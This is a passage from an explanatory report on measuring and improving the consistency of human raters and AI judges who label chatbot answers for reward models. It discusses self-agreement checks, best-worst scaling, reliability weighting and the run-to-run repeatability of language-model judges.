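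In practice, the check makes raters look more consistent than they are. A and C usually differ more in quality than either does from B, so raters seldom flip their choice between them. If the flip rate is 20% for A against B and for B against C, but 5% for A against C, only 7% of triples form circles. The formula would then give a self-agreement of 86%, but the true figure is about 75%.

Allowing ties makes each triple more informative. Amidei counts 27 possible patterns with ties, 13 of them consistent, so a rater choosing at random passes 48% of the time, compared with 75% without ties.

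The check can also flag a steady rater as inconsistent. Someone might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for kindness and C to A for brevity, and repeat all three choices a month later. Amidei accepts that the check suits a fixed criterion such as grammar better than a loose one such as overall quality. The check cannot detect a standard that shifts between sessions, and it doesn't apply to harm labels or scores on single answers.

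### Clearer instructions

Some instability comes from gaps in the instructions, which a developer can fix. Cook and colleagues describe a false claim that mosques stayed open during the COVID lockdown while churches had to close. A rater then sees a post saying only that churches had to close. If the false part was about mosques, the post is not misinformation, but the rater can't tell which part was false. The same person could reasonably choose either label on different days, and an extra line stating which part was false would settle it.

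Evidence that training makes individual raters steadier is mostly indirect. For SummEval, a dataset of ratings of news summaries, Haldar and Hockenmaier report that agreement between experts rose from 0.41 in a first round to 0.71 in a second. But experts who were already consistent could have moved towards a common standard without any change in self-agreement. The trained students in Section 3 had high self-agreement, but nobody had measured it before their training. Training also doesn't always improve accuracy. In research that Carragher and Hancock review, courses in face matching raise it by around 6% or not at all.

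A large developer can afford the 2,200 repeats needed to test new instructions. That test would be more useful than another comparison of trained and untrained people doing different tasks.

### Comparisons and best-worst scaling

Raters use rating scales in very different ways. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which compares two ways of collecting aesthetic judgments from experts, raters' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One rater gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. Comparing items in pairs removes these differences in scale use, and rankings from comparisons were closer to the group's consensus (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than rankings from scores (0.71 to 0.87).

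In best-worst scaling, a rater sees four items and picks the highest and the lowest, which gives the order of five of the six possible pairs. An item's score is the percentage of times raters picked it as highest minus the percentage of times they picked it as lowest. Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared this method with a nine-point rating scale on 3,207 words and phrases, using the same number of judgments for each. They split the judgments into random halves and correlated the scores from the two halves. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale, and best-worst scaling needed only 30% as many judgments to reach 0.95.

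The advantage was much larger for difficult items. For positive phrases containing a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", the correlations were 0.79 and 0.17. Judgments of borderline chatbot answers might improve in the same way, but reading four long answers takes far more effort than reading four phrases, and the number of judgments doesn't reflect that extra effort.

Both experiments measured agreement between raters or groups of raters. Kiritchenko and Mohammad retested the rating scale but not best-worst scaling. The claim that comparisons make one person's judgments steadier over time is therefore plausible but unproven.

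Comparing answers with each other also cannot give a harm rate. It can show that one answer is worse than another, but both might breach the policy, or neither might. A developer could address this by having raters compare each answer with a few reference answers that sit exactly on the policy's boundary.

### Asking the same person twice and averaging

In 2008, the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people factual questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked for a second, different guess. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either alone. According to figures that Steegen and colleagues list, averaging reduced the squared error of the first guess by about 8% when the second guess came immediately and by about 18% when it came three weeks later. Steegen and colleagues registered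 their methods in advance and found a benefit from averaging in both conditions.

Averaging judgments from different people helps more. Carragher and Hancock averaged three decisions about each pair of faces, each made on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same".

| | One person, first decision | Same person, three decisions | Three different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All in one session** | 81.8% correct | 84.0% | 88.5% |
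| **One session a week** | 80.0% correct | 83.9% | 88.5% |

The weekly gap added no clear benefit here. Averaging a person's answers removes only the part of their error that doesn't repeat. Some of it repeats whatever the interval, since one person's answers in different rounds correlated at 0.65 to 0.75, compared with 0.51 to 0.54 for answers from different people.

A developer who wants a label that reflects the policy or a shared view should therefore get a second judgment from a different rater. Broukhim and colleagues found that the reliability of ratings of written chatbot answers rose from 0.24 for one person to 0.74 for the average of about nine. Asking the same person again makes sense when the aim is to learn that person's own preference or when only one qualified expert is available.

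### Giving steady raters more weight

EffiARA, the method that Cook and colleagues developed for the misinformation project, gives each rater a reliability score:

reliability = λ × self-agreement + (1 − λ) × average agreement with other raters

Krippendorff's alpha measures both kinds of agreement, and λ sets the balance between them. The researchers rescaled the scores to average 1 and used them as weights when training a classifier to detect misinformation. They tested two models, with either a single label for each post or "soft" labels that preserve raters' uncertainty. The table gives the F1-score, where 1 is perfect.

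| | No weighting | Self-agreement only | Both kinds of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BERT, single labels** | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.677 |
| **BERT, soft labels** | 0.691 | 0.722 | 0.740 |
| **Llama, single labels** | 0.738 | 0.751 | 0.726 |
| **Llama, soft labels** | 0.730 | 0.732 | 0.756 |

*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) highlights the rise from 0.691 to 0.740. Over all four settings, though, weighting by self-agreement alone raised the score by an average of only 0.009, while results within a setting typically varied by 0.05 or more between test splits. The best BERT result was significantly better than its baseline (p = 0.008), but the best Llama result was not (p = 0.675). The BERT comparison also changed two things at once, adding weighting and replacing single labels with soft ones, so it cannot isolate the effect of weighting.

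A large effect is hard to believe because the six students' weights ranged only from 0.96 to 1.04, which is nearly the same as no weighting. The weights combined each student's self-agreement over time with their agreement with the other students. These two measures ranked the students in exactly opposite orders, so they almost cancelled out. The student who was most consistent over time agreed least with the others, perhaps because they consistently applied their own interpretation of the task. Weighting by self-agreement alone would have given that student the most influence.

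### The case against dropping inconsistent raters

Removing an unsteady rater is more drastic than giving their answers less weight, and a retest rarely provides enough evidence to justify it. Suppose every rater has a true self-agreement of 75% and repeats 20 answers. About one in ten will match on 12 or fewer by chance, so a rule that removes anyone at 60% or below would remove them even though they are as consistent as the other raters.

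Low self-agreement may also come from careful raters, who will sometimes choose one answer and sometimes the other when they find the two almost equally good. *Emotion Intensities in Tweets* (2017), which used best-worst scaling, treats inconsistent choices between close items as a useful signal because they give those items similar scores. Most reward models use close calls in the same way, as Section 7 explained. Without such raters, the model would learn from people who happen to have firmer opinions, and its scores would be too confident about pairs that divide most people.

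Dropping inconsistent raters can also remove a point of view. If people who find a topic complicated change their labels more often than people who always call it harmful, the remaining labels will be stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues worried about this in PluriHarms, but their measure of inconsistency could not establish that it happened.

Replacing a rater who has a low reliability score will usually raise agreement, which makes the decision to replace them look better than it was. Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues describe a project on Chinese news in which such a replacement raised average agreement from 0.396 to 0.465. The reliability score in EffiARA depends partly on agreement with other raters, so agreement would tend to rise whether the replaced rater was careless or saw the news differently.

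No one appears to have tested whether dropping inconsistent raters improves a reward model. EffiARA's experiments trained classifiers, and they weighted raters without removing any. Clear cases are a fairer basis for dismissal than borderline ones. A rater who keeps changing labels on answers that plainly breach the policy is probably not reading them, but one who changes only borderline labels deserves a conversation first. Kiritchenko and Mohammad discarded workers who scored below 70% on questions with known answers.

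### Automated judges

Replacing human raters with an AI model may not make judgments steadier, because models can also contradict themselves. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three openly available models three times each with identical prompts. When the models judged whether summaries were faithful to news articles, their self-agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. It fell to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, respectively, when they chose between chatbot conversations. Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of those choices.

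Much of this variation comes from sampling, the randomness in how a model picks its next word. Turning sampling off made a judge more repeatable but not more accurate.

| Balanced accuracy on summaries | One run, average | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1** | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| **Qwen 3** | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

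Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning sampling off hurts performance, but the losses are no larger than the normal variation between runs. The gains from voting are more convincing.

Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, tested four models from 2025 or earlier on 122 patient summaries written by medical students. Each model scored every summary five times under each of four kinds of prompt, rating six features such as factual accuracy. The ICC was at least 0.88 in every case, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels, ranged from 0.32 to 1.00.

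The ICCs look better partly because they describe the average of five runs. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an ICC of 0.88 for five runs corresponds to about 0.59 for one, and most developers run a judge only once. The five runs also took place within an hour or two. A company may update its model months later, so a developer should keep a fixed set of answers and have the judge rescore them after every update.

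Claude Sonnet 4 was the most repeatable judge but not the most accurate. With a prompt that contained no examples, it gave identical scores in all five runs (a kappa of 1.00) but matched the experts' agreed scores only 59% of the time. Mistral Large had a kappa of 0.66 with the same prompt and matched the experts 76% of the time. A model that misinterprets a criterion will make the same mistake on every run, like the rater in Section 1 who misread the policy on doses, and voting will not correct it. Adding worked examples with explanations raised Claude's accuracy to 71% and barely changed its repeatability.

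Repeatable judges can still be inconsistent in other ways. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes judges that make circular choices, or that score one answer higher but prefer the other in a direct comparison. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 people and six models score the same 150 items on three scales. Average scores were highly reliable within each group on every scale, but people and models agreed most on the 0 to 5 scale and least on the 0 to 10 scale.

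Human inconsistency makes any of these judges look worse than it is. Haldar and Hockenmaier suggest that people's self-agreement sets an upper bound on the self-agreement to expect from a judge, but Claude's identical scores show that software can be as repeatable as its settings allow. What human noise does limit is the judge's measured agreement with people, through the accuracy ceiling described in Section 2. If that ceiling is 85.4%, a judge that gives the dominant label 95% of the time will match this share of the raters' labels:

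0.95 × 0.854 + 0.05 × 0.146 = 81.9%

A developer who expected 95% might reject this judge, although most of its apparent errors are the raters' own flips. Retesting the raters would reveal those flips, but not a misreading of the policy that the raters share and repeat. If they shared one, a judge that copied their mistake would score higher than one that applied the policy correctly.
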